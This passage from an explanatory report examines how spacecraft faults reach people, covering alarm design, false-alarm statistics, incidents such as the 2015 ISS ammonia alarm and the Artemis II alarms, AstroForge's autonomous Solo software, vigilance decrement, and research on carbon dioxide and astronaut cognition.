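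The accident weakens the claim that people reliably diagnose faults nobody planned for, but it does not show that software would have done better. The suit had no sensor for loose water in the helmet, and the first warning was the water Parmitano felt on his head. NASA later added an absorbent pad and a breathing tube to its helmets, which gave astronauts a prepared response to a danger that had surprised everyone.

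### A spacecraft that takes no commands

The American asteroid-mining company AstroForge has developed an artificial intelligence model called Solo to coordinate an uncrewed spacecraft's functions and make decisions during flight. The company said in a statement that its Autonomy-1 mission will fly "without a single command from the ground" after it separates from its rocket (quoted in Wall, 2026, *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027*). The spacecraft will still send data back to Earth.

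Clubic's *Un vaisseau spatial piloté par une IA* reports that Solo monitors nearly 2,500 sensors for anomalies and decides what to do next. It works on top of AstroForge's conventional flight software, which is deterministic (the same inputs always produce the same output). The company plans to launch Autonomy-1 in 2027 on the first flight of Stoke Space's Nova rocket, carrying a NASA instrument for studying the Sun.

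AstroForge argues that specialist teams and ground stations are expensive, and that the usual way of operating spacecraft becomes harder to sustain as their number grows. Clubic cites NASA's OSIRIS-REx mission to the asteroid Bennu, for which about a hundred operators worked eight-hour shifts. Communication can also fail. Aerospace America reports that AstroForge lost its first asteroid spacecraft, Odin, to a communications failure about 24 hours after launch in February 2025. A spacecraft that needs no commands might continue after such a failure if its other equipment still works.

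To prepare for Autonomy-1, the company intends to test Solo on DeepSpace-2, a 200-kilogram spacecraft bound for a metallic asteroid. Solo will analyse data and propose decisions, but engineers will stay in control and the spacecraft will not carry out the proposals. Clubic gives a launch date at the end of 2026, alongside Intuitive Machines' IM-3 lunar lander. Foust (2026), in *Dodging bullets and firing blanks*, reports that IM-3 has since slipped into 2027, and the heading of AstroForge's *DeepSpace-2 Launching 2027* gives the same year. DeepSpace-2 and Autonomy-1 are now due in the same year, which could leave less time to learn from the test before Autonomy-1 launches.

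If Autonomy-1 succeeds, it will show that one spacecraft can complete a useful mission without instructions from Earth. It would also be evidence that people don't need to approve every routine decision or stand by in large teams to make them. But the flight would test Solo's ability to diagnose unfamiliar faults only if some occur.

Even if Solo met three unexpected faults and handled all of them correctly, its failure rate could still be as high as 63 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Solo would have to handle about 59 faults in a row without a mistake to bring that upper limit down to 5 percent. One flight is unlikely to provide that many, but a simulator could.

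Much less is also at stake on an uncrewed spacecraft. AstroForge can turn off an instrument, wait for the batteries to charge or accept the loss of DeepSpace-2, which will cost about $10 million, according to Aerospace America. A life-support system has to keep working while the software looks for the fault, and a wrong guess could kill the crew. Autonomy-1 can also respond only with equipment that software can command, whereas work on the oxygen generator in 2010 required someone to disconnect a hose and replace a part.

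The trial on DeepSpace-2 may be more relevant to crewed spacecraft than the mission without commands. Engineers will be able to compare Solo's proposals with their own decisions on the same data, without letting the software act. NASA could test diagnostic software on the station's life support in the same way, including on the slow, confusing failures that controllers now work through by hand.

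## Alarms: how a fault reaches a person and how often it is false

Controllers find some slow faults by studying trends, but people usually learn of urgent faults from the onboard caution and warning system, which compares measurements with limits and raises alarms graded by urgency. Many of these alarms are false, and the crew often has to act before anyone can tell whether an alarm is real.

### From a sensor to a procedure

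Suppose a cabin starts to leak. A pressure sensor produces an electrical signal that changes with the air pressure, and a computer turns the signal into a number and passes it on. On the station, this computer is a multiplexer/demultiplexer (MDM), which handles many streams of data at once.

Software compares each reading, or how fast it is changing, with a limit. It usually raises an alarm only after several bad readings in a row, a rule engineers call a persistence check. This check doesn't catch a sensor or an MDM that keeps giving the same wrong value.

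If the reading passes the check, the software raises an alarm in the class that engineers assigned to that event before the flight. The station uses four classes:

| Class | Meaning | Illustrative example | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Immediate threat to life | Fire, rapid loss of pressure, toxic air | The whole crew responds at once |
| Warning | Serious harm likely without prompt action | A main cooling loop stops | Crew or controllers act immediately |
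| Caution | Not yet urgent, but could get worse | One of two fans stops | Someone investigates soon |
| Advisory | Information about the state of a system | A tank needs refilling | Someone notes it, with no tone |

The tone identifies the alarm's class, even for people who are asleep or facing away from a display. A text message gives the details. In an emergency, software starts an automatic response, such as stopping the fans, while the crew carries out memorised first actions. The crew then opens the written procedure for that message. Controllers also see the alarm if the spacecraft is in radio contact.

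An alarm's class shows how urgent the event would be if it were real, but not how likely it is to be real, so a false emergency alarm sounds the same as a true one.

Controllers can also turn off an alarm when planned work would trigger it, such as cleaning that could raise dust near a smoke detector. Someone then has to watch for a real fire another way and remember to turn the alarm back on.

### Misses and false alarms

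Signal detection theory describes the choice engineers face when they set an alarm limit. Readings vary even when nothing is wrong, and a small leak may produce a reading that also occurs on a normal day. When that happens, no limit can perfectly separate leaks from normal variation. A more sensitive limit catches more leaks but raises more false alarms. Engineers can reduce both missed leaks and false alarms only with better evidence, such as a less noisy sensor or a second measurement.

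Even a very good detector can produce mostly false alarms if the fault is rare. Take a hypothetical spacecraft that has a real leak on 1 day in 1,000. Its detector catches 99 percent of leaks and gives a false alarm on 1 in 100 of the days without one. Bayes' rule gives the chance that an alarm is real:

**P(leak | alarm) = P(alarm | leak) × P(leak) / P(alarm)**

The vertical bar means "given". Alarms come from leaks and from normal days, so the calculation is:

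**(0.99 × 0.001) / (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) = 0.09**

In 100,000 days there would be 100 leaks, and the detector would catch 99 of them. It would also raise 999 false alarms on the 99,900 normal days. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, or 9 percent, would be real.

The absence of an alarm from the same detector is much more informative. The detector would miss one leak in those 100,000 days, so the chance of a leak on a day without an alarm is about 1 in 99,000.

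Moving the limit changes these figures. The next table assumes that readings follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with the same spread on leak days and normal days, and that the detector is otherwise the same as the one above.

| False alarms on normal days | Leaks caught | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 99.96% | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 99% | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 94% | 49% |
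| 1 in 10,000 | 82% | 89% |

To make most alarms real, engineers would have to accept missing at least one leak in twenty.

Adding a second measurement can help more than changing the alarm limit. Before any alarm, the odds of a leak are 1 to 999. An alarm from this detector multiplies the odds by 99, to about 1 to 10. If a second, equally good detector also raises an alarm, the odds become about 10 to 1 in favour of a leak. If it does not, they return to 1 to 999. This only works if the two detectors fail independently. Two readings that pass through the same faulty computer may agree and both be wrong.

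### Why the crew still has to respond

An alarm that is false nine times out of ten can still be worth obeying every time. The crew should respond whenever the expected loss from ignoring the alarm is greater than the cost of responding:

**chance the alarm is real × loss if ignored > cost of responding**

Suppose that responding to an alarm takes one working day and prevents all the harm, and that ignoring a real leak does as much damage as losing 10,000 working days. The 10,000 figure is arbitrary, and arguably low for the death of a crew. With a 0.09 probability that the alarm is real, ignoring it does as much damage on average as losing 0.09 × 10,000, or about 900, working days, while responding takes one. Under these assumptions, the crew should respond even if only 1 alarm in 5,000 is real.

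With these losses, the best limit is more sensitive than the one in the example. Expected losses are lowest at about one false alarm a month, provided the crew responds to all of them.

The answer can change if the response is itself dangerous, or if the crew can check the alarm quickly before doing anything irreversible. Crews often take a protective step first and look for evidence afterwards, as the station's crew did in January 2015.

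### The ammonia alarm of 14 January 2015

A ruptured heat exchanger can let toxic ammonia from the station's external cooling loops into an internal water loop, and from there into the cabin.

To detect ammonia leaking into the water loop, software monitors the accumulator, a tank that absorbs changes in the water's volume. According to *ISS returning to normal following false ammonia leak alert* (Harding, 2015), in a fast leak the accumulator would quickly fill to 100 percent, and the loop would then rupture, releasing water and ammonia and suddenly raising the cabin pressure. In a slow leak, the accumulator level would rise gradually, and instruments might not detect ammonia in the cabin air for as long as a day.

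Telemetry indicated a possible leak in the Node 2 module at 3:58 a.m. Houston time, according to NASA's *ISS Daily Summary Report* (2015). The accumulator reading for one of the module's water loops had jumped by 15 percentage points, to 55 percent, and the loop pressure had risen by about 5 kilopascals. *Toward Evidence-Driven Human-Agent-Robot Teaming for Earth-Independent Anomaly Triage* (Lopez-Francos, Shalal and Gallagher, 2026), which replays the incident with a software agent and a robot, gives the alarm text as "TOXIC ATMOSPHERE Node 2 LTL IFHX NH3 Leak Detected". LTL is the module's low temperature loop, IFHX is its heat exchanger and NH3 is ammonia.

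Two seconds later, three circuit cards in one of the module's MDMs failed an automatic self-test. Controllers could no longer see the accumulator reading that had helped trigger the alarm.

The six crew members put on breathing masks, moved to the Russian segment and closed the hatch. Lopez-Francos and colleagues write that software inhibited the ventilation, while Harding lists shutting it off as one of the crew's actions. The two accounts are consistent if the crew completed or confirmed what the software had begun. Measurements in the Russian segment found no ammonia.

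Meanwhile, controllers shut down the suspect water loop, bypassed its heat exchanger and stopped the pump on the external ammonia loop. They also vented nitrogen to lower the ammonia pressure. These steps would have limited a real leak, but they left much of the station's equipment without cooling, so controllers had to switch some of it off.

Cabin pressure did not rise at first, and controllers let the crew back into the US segment. The crew found no ammonia there either. Then the pressure rose, as it would in a real leak, and the crew retreated again.

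Engineers eventually concluded that the response to the false alarm had caused this rise, which was also a false sign. Harding reports that they attributed the rise to the stopped ventilation and thought the equipment shutdowns and the crew's breathing apparatus might have contributed.

The most direct test was to measure ammonia in the US segment's air, but the only instrument that could have done so was in the Japanese module. Nobody had plugged it in, and the crew could not do so from behind a closed hatch.

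The other evidence did not match a leak. The accumulator had jumped partway but had not filled, and cabin pressure had not surged at the start. Controllers restarted the water loop to get more data and turned the MDM off and on again. The accumulator reading then returned to normal. By late morning Eastern time, NASA no longer believed there had been a leak, according to updates in SpaceRef's *International Space Station Alarm Situation Resolved*. The false reading had come from the MDM.

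The crew still took precautions against toxic air when they went back in. collectSPACE (2015) reports that Terry Virts and Samantha Cristoforetti entered first, wearing masks, and sampled the air. They found no ammonia. Based on NASA's times, the US segment had been closed for about ten hours, apart from the crew's brief earlier return.

The alarm did more than postpone one day's work. Controllers had to bring the ammonia loop back slowly, because cold liquid ammonia could have frozen the water in a heat exchanger. According to NASA's report of 16 January, half of the power loads in three modules were still off two days after the alarm. Harding nevertheless found little effect on the experiments.

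*Astronauts find no leak in US module of space station* (Kramer, 2015) reports, citing a NASA spokesman, that a false ammonia alarm had forced crews out of the US segment for the third time in more than 15 years. False evacuations are rare enough, at about one every five years, that crews can treat every ammonia alarm as real. During this evacuation, controllers also had hours to work carefully because the crew was behind a closed hatch in a separate segment with its own life support, a refuge that a small capsule lacks.

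### The alarms of Artemis II

In April 2026, four astronauts flew around the Moon on Artemis II, the first crewed flight of NASA's Orion capsule. The crew received a warning of a suspected cabin leak shortly before the engine burn that would send them out of Earth orbit.

Accounts differ on when the warning came. Glavred's *Жахливе попередження*, citing the Daily Mail, puts it 20 minutes after the engine started, but two crew members put it before the burn. Astronaut Jeremy Hansen said in an interview during the flight that it came with less than 20 minutes to go (*Mensagem de alerta causou 'pequena surpresa' a astronautas da Artemis 2*, 2026), and pilot Victor Glover recalled it coming 15 minutes before the burn (Dobrijevic, 2026, *'Cabin leak suspected'*). NASA had scheduled the burn for 7:49 p.m. Eastern time on 2 April, so the warning probably came at about 7:30 to 7:35.

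Hansen said he wondered whether the crew would have to cancel the burn, put on spacesuits and work out how to get home within a day. Mission Control confirmed that the cabin pressure was good, which matched what the crew saw on board, and the burn went ahead. Flight director Judd Frieling later called the warning a "false indication" and told reporters, "We quickly knew that there was no leak" (quoted in Harker, 2026, *Artemis II astronauts received terrifying warning message*).

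The leak formula given earlier implies that a 1 square centimetre hole in a 20-cubic-metre capsule would lower the pressure by about 6 percent in the first minute, so a steady gauge would rule out a hole of that size almost at once. The check is weaker for a 1 square millimetre hole, which would take about 17 minutes to lower the pressure by 1 percent. That is roughly all the time the crew had before the burn. According to Dobrijevic, Glover thinks a warning five minutes later could have changed everything.

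Another alarm woke all four astronauts in the night with a warning of a fuel leak. The procedure called for immediate action, and Hansen began preparing to shut down the propellant system. But commander Reid Wiseman recalled in CBS News' *Artemis crew tells kids at town hall* that the alarm kept coming and going, when it would normally have stayed on. The crew quickly talked it over and decided to hold off, because the procedure would have shut down the entire fuel system. Checks found no leak, according to La Gaceta's *Susto en el viaje a la Luna*.

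Shutting down Orion's fuel system by mistake could have been dangerous, because the spacecraft needs it to steer and to correct its path home. The flickering was evidence against a steady leak but not proof, since a real reading that hovers near its limit can also make an alarm flicker.

On the second-to-last day of Artemis II, with the spacecraft about 80,000 miles (129,000 kilometres) from Earth, a smoke detector set off the fire alarm. Software shut down ventilation and power systems, according to SpaceQ's *Jeremy Hansen and Artemis II crew discuss historic lunar mission*. In an interview transcribed in FindTube's *Jeremy Hansen on Artemis II*, Hansen said the cabin went "dead quiet" when the fans stopped, and that the crew moved around sniffing for smoke.

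Stopping the fans keeps fresh oxygen from reaching a fire. But moving air then no longer carries smoke to the detectors, so the crew has to search, and exhaled carbon dioxide starts to collect. The crew had trained to use "no fast hands", which means assessing the spacecraft before touching anything. They restored the systems with Mission Control. Wiseman said it was "tense for a few minutes" but not scary (Aerospace America). O Liberal's *Comandante da missão Artemis II relata momento tenso da missão* notes that he did not explain what had caused the alarm. The detector may have malfunctioned or reacted to something harmless in the air.

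Hansen also said that an alarm woke the crew almost every night. They had to check each one before going back to sleep, and even a check that takes only a few minutes means lost sleep.

### When one fault sets off many alarms

True alarms can also be hard to use when many arrive at once. Machines that share power, cooling or air tend to fail together, and each may raise its own alarm. The 2013 cooling-loop failure on the station set off more than 30 alarms. Engineers call this an alarm flood. Guidance for industrial plants commonly treats more than about ten new alarms in ten minutes as too many for one operator.

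If a person needs one minute to read each alarm and work out where it fits, 30 alarms take half an hour. If the most important alarm is at a random place in the list, the person will take about 15 minutes on average to reach it. That delay might be acceptable when a cooling loop stops on the station, but it would be far too long when a hole leaves a capsule crew seven minutes of reserve time.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that two operators faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. That is about one every two and a half seconds, too fast for anyone to diagnose what is wrong with a plant. Operators in this position tend to silence alarms just to stop the noise, and may silence an important one with the rest.

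In 1969, lightning struck Apollo 12 about 36 seconds after launch and disconnected the spacecraft's fuel cells. Warning lights came on across the panel, and the telemetry reaching Houston was garbled. Many of the lights were correct, but none showed the common cause. Flight controller John Aaron recognised the pattern of bad data from a test he had seen about a year earlier. He recommended switching the equipment that processed the sensor signals to its backup setting, which restored the readings.

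### The cry-wolf effect

The calculation that favours responding to every alarm depends on people doing so. After enough false alarms, they may respond more slowly or stop responding, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect.

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) tested how the share of false alarms affects whether people respond. Participants worked on a demanding task while alarms sounded. Depending on the group, 25, 50 or 75 percent of the alarms were true. About 90 percent of participants matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, so people who heard mostly false alarms ignored most alarms. The rest responded to nearly all alarms or nearly none.

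If a crew behaved this way with the hypothetical leak detector and responded to only 9 percent of its alarms, they would act on about 9 percent of real leaks, although the detector catches 99 percent of them. The least sensitive limit in the table could protect this crew better. The detector would catch only 82 percent of leaks, but the crew would respond to 89 percent of its alarms and so act on about 73 percent of leaks.

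Astronauts probably would not behave like the participants in an emergency. The participants risked little by ignoring an alarm, and they had another task to do. Astronauts train for years to respond to alarms, and their lives depend on doing so. The effect is more plausible for cautions, which are more frequent and less frightening.

Evidence from real work is also less worrying. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, analysed 495 alerts that warned air traffic controllers of aircraft coming too close together. About 45 percent were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no sign that these controllers ignored true alerts or responded to them more slowly. Controllers had often begun to separate the aircraft before the alert sounded.

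Those controllers could judge each alert by looking at the aircraft on their own displays. An Orion crew could use its pressure gauge to check a cabin-leak warning. In 2015, the station's crew had no such check for ammonia in the closed-off US segment. False alarms are likely to do less harm where people have a quick, independent way to check them.

### Better alarms and their costs

The simplest problem to fix is a flickering alarm. Engineers can set one limit for turning the alarm on and a slightly safer one for turning it off, so that a reading hovering near the first limit does not trigger it repeatedly. The alarm then stays on for a while after the problem has gone. If a hovering reading caused the flicker that contributed to the Artemis II crew's doubt about the fuel leak, using two limits would have prevented it.

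*Grouping* combines related alarms under one heading. Instead of 30 messages, the crew might see "cooling loop stopped", with the affected equipment listed beneath it. This helps them find the main problem faster, but they can miss a new, unrelated fault that gets added to the list. The display therefore needs to alert them again whenever an alarm is added to the group.

*Suppression* goes further and hides alarms that follow from a fault the crew already knows about. If a cooling loop has stopped, software can hold back the high-temperature alarms from equipment on that loop. But one of those machines may be overheating for a different reason, such as an electrical short, and its alarm would be hidden too. Engineers also have to work out in advance which alarms follow from which faults, and a mistake could hide a real emergency. Emergency alarms are therefore poor candidates for suppression.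 For other alarms, software can silence the tone and keep the message in a log, though somebody then has to read it.

A *likelihood alarm* shows how probable a fault is, for example by using one signal for "possible leak" and another for "probable leak". Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) tested such alarms in *Likelihood Alarm Displays*. Participants kept a moving target aligned while judging whether a set of numbers contained a signal. A simulated monitoring system indicated how likely a signal was, by colour or synthetic speech. These alarms helped participants divide their attention between the two tasks and did not necessarily add to their mental effort.

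The hypothetical detector shows the limits of this approach. Suppose it reports a "probable leak" at the setting that gives a false alarm on 1 normal day in 1,000, and a "possible leak" for weaker readings that meet only the 1-in-100 setting. About 49 percent of the "probable" alarms would be real, but only about 0.5 percent of the "possible" ones. A crew would soon learn to ignore the "possible" alarms, even though they would include about 5 percent of all leaks. With the costs used earlier, even a 0.5 percent chance of a leak would justify the full response.

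The two grades therefore save effort only if the crew has an easier response to a "possible leak", such as watching the pressure gauge for a few minutes. The grades also depend on knowing how often leaks happen, and a new spacecraft has almost no record to base an estimate on. If leaks were ten times rarer than engineers assumed, only about 9 percent of the "probable" alarms would be real.

Adding an independent sensor avoids some of these problems because it supplies new evidence instead of reprocessing existing data. It also adds mass, uses power, and needs maintenance by the crew. The sensor has to be working when the alarm sounds, and the crew has to be able to read it from wherever they have taken shelter.

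## Why people miss things when little happens

An alarm sounds only when a reading crosses a limit. Before that, a fault appears only as a change in the numbers on a screen, and someone has to notice the change and recognize that it matters. Psychologists call the ability to keep watching for rare events sustained attention, or vigilance. It declines over a long watch, even in people who are trying hard.

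### Mackworth's clock

*An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* traces the systematic study of the problem to the psychologist Norman Mackworth, who noticed during the Second World War that radar operators missed more signals the longer they watched. He recreated their task in the laboratory and published the results in 1948. Participants watched a pointer move around a blank clock face in small jumps, about one a second. They had to press a key whenever it jumped twice the usual distance. Each session lasted two hours, with 12 double jumps at irregular intervals in each half-hour.

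Participants missed about 15 percent of the 12 double jumps in the first half-hour and slightly more than a quarter of the 12 in each half-hour after that. When Mackworth had people alternate half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, their accuracy stayed close to its starting level.

Researchers call this fall in detection the vigilance decrement. *Relationship of Event-Related Potentials to the Vigilance Decrement* lists reports of it from air traffic control, nuclear power plants and airport baggage screening. It has become more important as automation takes over moment-to-moment work and leaves people to supervise, according to *Examining the Role of Task Requirements in the Magnitude of the Vigilance Decrement*. *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* reports that rare events and poor displays make the decline worse.

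A watcher may miss a signal because they can no longer tell it from normal variation, or because they notice something odd but have become reluctant to respond. In Mackworth's task, fewer than 1 percent of the jumps were the double jumps that participants had to report, so they had good reason to become sceptical when they thought they saw one. A controller who can't see the difference needs a break or a better display, while one who hesitates may only need a rule that it is always acceptable to query an odd reading.

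A life-support controller's job is less monotonous than watching Mackworth's clock, because controllers plan, talk and send commands while software checks readings against limits. But the events that matter most are far rarer than the 24 signals an hour in Mackworth's test. At the station's average of 1.7 urgent anomalies a year and three shifts a day, one occurs about every 640 shifts, which is longer than any laboratory experiment can keep people watching.

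### Why attention fades

Psychologists still disagree about the cause. *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* (2022) calls resource depletion the predominant explanation. On this view, watching is hard mental work that draws on a limited capacity and never pauses long enough for that capacity to recover.

Several experiments support this. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025), a review of the theories, cites studies in which performance declined more steeply on more demanding tasks, and sleep deprivation seemed to steepen the decline further. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* describes experiments in which performance declined more among people who had to hold both spatial and verbal information in mind than among those who had to hold only one kind.

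According to underload theories, people miss things because watching demands too little of them. They get bored and begin to respond automatically, or their minds wander. Early versions attributed this to falling arousal, but *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* points out that low arousal could not explain why people find watching tiring and stressful. Mind-wandering theories explain this better, since it takes effort to keep returning to a dull task.

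In *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement*, people who expected a reward lost less vigilance over time. Underload theories predict this, because money gives people a reason to care about a dull task. The result is harder to explain with the depletion theory, since money cannot restore an exhausted capacity. A defender of that theory could reply that unpaid participants had been holding some effort back.

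A newer proposal, resource-control theory, combines the two. Under this theory, a person's capacity stays about the same during a watch, but their control over it weakens, so more of it goes to unrelated thoughts. The 2022 experiment tested this and found that vigilance and control declined together. That result fits the theory but doesn't show that weaker control caused the decline in vigilance.

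The disagreement affects how mission control should organise a quiet night. If watching depletes controllers' attention, extra tasks will make them worse at it, but if they are bored, some extra work may help. Shorter watches should help in either case.

### Slow drifts

A slow drift is harder to notice than a sudden failure because each reading looks almost the same as the one before, and people gradually adjust their idea of what is normal. Before Luca Parmitano's helmet filled with water in 2013, his colleagues had become used to finding small amounts there.

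In the partial failure described earlier, the station's equipment absorbs the carbon dioxide of only six of its seven crew members. The level rises by about 0.019 mmHg an hour, which is 0.15 over an eight-hour shift and 0.46 over a day. If individual readings typically vary by 0.2 mmHg for other reasons (an assumed figure), no controller will see anything unusual on their own shift, and each will hand over a cabin that looks normal.

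A trend display solves part of this problem by using all the readings at once. Software can fit a straight line through them and estimate how fast the level is rising. If the errors in the readings are independent, the uncertainty in that estimate is:

**standard error of the slope = σ × √(12 / (n(n² − 1)))**

Here σ is the typical variation of a single reading and n is the number of equally spaced readings. With 24 hourly readings, the standard error is 0.006 mmHg an hour. The drift is about three times as large, so one day of data gives good evidence that the rise is real. If the level started at 3 mmHg, a fixed alarm at 6 mmHg would take six and a half days to sound.

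In real data, carbon dioxide rises when people exercise or gather in one module and falls when they leave, so neighbouring readings tend to err in the same direction. This would make the true uncertainty larger than the formula gives. Comparing the same hours on successive days removes some of this variation.

The time scale of the display also matters, because this drift looks flat on a plot of the last hour but is an obvious slope on a plot of the last week. A useful display would also mark the limit and project when the level will reach it. Someone still has to look at the plot, so software could raise an alert when the slope becomes too steep, though it would add false alarms of its own.

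People inside the cabin may not notice the drift either. A headache that develops over several days is easy to blame on poor sleep.

### Sleep and attention in orbit

Poor sleep is common in space. *Sleep, time, and space* (Maki, Fink and Weaver, 2022) reviewed 28 studies of pilots, truck drivers and astronauts and found that about six hours of sleep a night was common. Space crews also have to be ready to wake for alarms, like those that sounded at night on Artemis II.

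Station astronauts have tested their own attention with the Reaction Self-Test, which is described in *Dynamic ensemble prediction of cognitive performance in spaceflight*. The astronaut watches a box on a laptop and presses the space bar as soon as a millisecond counter appears. The counter reappears after a random wait of two to five seconds, and the test lasts three minutes. Astronauts take it in the morning and before bed. Practice barely improves the scores, but lost sleep clearly worsens them, so the test is useful for detecting fatigue.

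In *Cognitive performance in ISS astronauts on 6-month low earth orbit missions*, Dev, Khader and colleagues (2024) cite research in which station astronauts who had slept five hours or less did worse on a test of sustained attention. In their own study, 25 astronauts aged 33 to 61 took ten tests of memory, reasoning, attention and other abilities once before the flight, twice in orbit and twice after landing.

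The group's performance was stable overall, but early in the flight the astronauts were slower on three tests. Their accuracy was about the same as before. The table converts the published averages into approximate reaction times.

| Test | Average before flight | Slowing early in flight |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory: does this shape match the one two back? | 553 ms | About 75 ms (1.2 standard deviations) |
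| Processing speed: which number goes with this symbol? | 1,209 ms | About 115 ms (0.8 standard deviations) |
| Sustained attention: press when the counter appears | About 210 ms | About 6 ms (0.5 standard deviations) |

The six-millisecond slowing on the attention test is statistically a medium-sized effect because astronauts differ so little from one another, but it would make no difference to someone responding to an alarm. Astronauts slowed by roughly a tenth or slightly more on the other two tests, which might matter when a crew has to work through many readings quickly.

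Averages can also hide individual low scores. About 12 percent of all scores during and after the flight, and 20 percent of those on the speed measure of the attention test, were at least 1.5 standard deviations below the group's average before launch. Dev and colleagues found no evidence that low scores were more common overall than in other healthy groups, but they note that even a brief lapse can be catastrophic in space.

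The study found no consistent link between test scores and how long astronauts said they had slept the night before. They reported an average of 6.4 hours in orbit and 7.2 soon after landing. Because these were self-reports, the result is weak evidence that sleep doesn't matter. The first test in orbit came about 29 days after launch, so the study also missed the early weeks, when adapting to weightlessness may be hardest.

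Other evidence points more clearly to sleep loss. *Cognitive Performance During Confinement and Sleep Restriction in NASA's Human Exploration Research Analog (HERA)* reports on small crews living in isolation in a NASA habitat on Earth. Up to two weeks of confinement had no clear effect on the same set of tests, but a night without sleep impaired sustained attention. In *Local sleep-like events during wakefulness*, Petit, Cebolla and colleagues (2019) found that parts of a station astronaut's brain can briefly show activity resembling sleep while the astronaut is awake, and that these events were related to lower alertness.

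Performance also varies from person to person. *Molecular and physiological changes in the SpaceX Inspiration4 civilian crew* reports that the mission's four members were significantly slower on four tests in orbit, including the attention test. One person's poor performance early in the flight accounted for part of this result. In a crew of four, the weakest performer may matter more than the average, especially if that person is the only one awake.

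*Future research directions to identify risks and mitigation strategies for neurostructural, ocular, and behavioral changes*, a report by a NASA and European Space Agency expert group, suggests why astronauts describe "space fog" while tests often find no significant change. Samples are small, repeated practice can hide a decline, and the tests may not be sensitive enough. Highly trained people may also compensate for a while. In addition, a three-minute reaction test ends long before a vigilance decrement like the one Mackworth measured would appear. The tests show that astronauts can respond quickly when they know a signal is coming, but not that they would notice one after hours of quiet.

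There are no published test results for flight controllers comparable to the astronauts'. The review by Maki and colleagues covers pilots and truck drivers, who also work irregular hours, but not controllers. A night controller works when the body clock makes most people sleepiest and the back rooms are empty. The false ammonia alarm of 2015 came at 3:58 a.m. Houston time. Unlike astronauts, who sleep inside the spacecraft that may fail, controllers can go home and recover after a shift.

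### When carbon dioxide affects the crew

A life-support fault can also impair the people who have to fix it. If rising carbon dioxide slows the crew's thinking, the repair takes longer, the level rises further and the crew gets slower still. How serious this would be depends on the level at which thinking suffers, and researchers disagree about that.

The best-known evidence from the station concerns headaches. In the study of 49 astronauts described earlier, NASA flight surgeon Jennifer Law and her colleagues found that the odds of reporting a headache doubled with each 1 mmHg increase in carbon dioxide. Occupational Health & Safety's *Study Indicates CO2 May Cause Astronauts' Headaches* (2014) reports that the weekly risk fell from about 3.3 to 1.6 percent after controllers took steps to keep the level at or below 4 mmHg.

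Law's team drew on astronauts' private video conferences with their doctors and on medical team meetings, according to Air & Space Magazine's *Why Living in Space Can be a Pain in the Head*. The team considered headaches in the first week separately, because adapting to weightlessness can cause them.

Van Oosterhout, Perenboom and colleagues (2024), in *Frequency and Clinical Features of Space Headache Experienced by Astronauts During Long-Haul Space Flights*, found no link between the number of headaches and the carbon dioxide level. They gave 24 astronauts a questionnaire every day for the first week and weekly after that. Twenty-two of them reported a total of 378 headaches.

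The two studies may have counted different things. At the weekly risk in Law's study, an astronaut would report less than one headache in five months. In the questionnaire study, the median astronaut with headaches had nine, over stays averaging about five months. Astronauts evidently don't tell their doctors about most headaches. Carbon dioxide might mainly affect the more severe ones, and many mild headaches with other causes could hide its effect.

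Headaches are also only an indirect sign of trouble with thinking. In a NASA conference paper, Law and colleagues write that crew members reported missing steps or working slowly through procedures at 2.7 to 3.0 mmHg, which is within the station's normal range. These are self-reports, and an astronaut who misses a step may be tired, busy or distracted. The paper's evidence helped NASA choose its 3 mmHg limit, which it describes as a compromise between crew health and what the equipment can achieve.

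Laboratory experiments can separate the effects of carbon dioxide from these other causes. Satish, Mendell and colleagues (2012), in *Is CO2 an Indoor Pollutant?*, tested 22 people, mostly university students, at 600, 1,000 and 2,500 parts per million (about 0.5, 0.8 and 1.9 mmHg at sea level). They injected pure carbon dioxide into a room and kept the ventilation constant. Neither the participants nor the person giving the test knew the level.

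In each two-and-a-half-hour session, participants took a computer test called the Strategic Management Simulation, which presents realistic problems and scores how people handle them on nine scales. At 1,000 parts per million, scores on seven scales were 11 to 23 percent lower than at 600. At 2,500, they were 44 to 94 percent lower. The score on one scale rose because people concentrated more on narrow activities. The researchers note that people under the influence of alcohol show a similar focus on detail at the expense of the wider problem. Someone diagnosing a problem in this state could pursue one explanation for too long.

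Satish and colleagues called the effects they found "so large for some metrics as to almost defy credibility" and asked other researchers to repeat the work. *Associations of Cognitive Function Scores with Carbon Dioxide, Ventilation, and Volatile Organic Compound Exposures in Office Workers* found lower scores on the same test at about 950 parts per million of carbon dioxide, and larger drops at 1,400.

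In *Effects of acute exposures to carbon dioxide on decision making and cognition*, Scully, Basner and colleagues (2019), including Satish, did not find the same pattern. They tested 22 people, with an average age of 39, at NASA's Johnson Space Center at carbon dioxide levels of up to 5,000 parts per million (3.8 mmHg). Participants took both the decision-making test and the ten tests that Dev's team later used. Scores on most of the decision-making scales fell at 1,200 parts per million, but at 2,500 and 5,000 most were as good as at 600 or better. If carbon dioxide had caused the drop, scores should have fallen further at the higher levels.

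Scully and colleagues also compare their results with a study by Rodeheffer of 36 US Navy submariners, who showed no significant loss even at 15,000 parts per million (11.4 mmHg). The scores for strategy show how far apart the three studies are:

| Study | Participants | Strategy score at 600 ppm | Strategy score at 2,500 ppm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satish and colleagues | 22, mostly students | 27.2 | 1.7 |
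| Rodeheffer | 36 submariners | 16.6 | 16.1 |
| Scully and colleagues | 22 astronaut-like adults | 21.5 | 22.1 |

One possible explanation is that the participants were submariners and space workers, who may be better at noticing when they slow down and compensating for it. But this does not explain why the astronaut-like group did worse at 1,200 parts per million.

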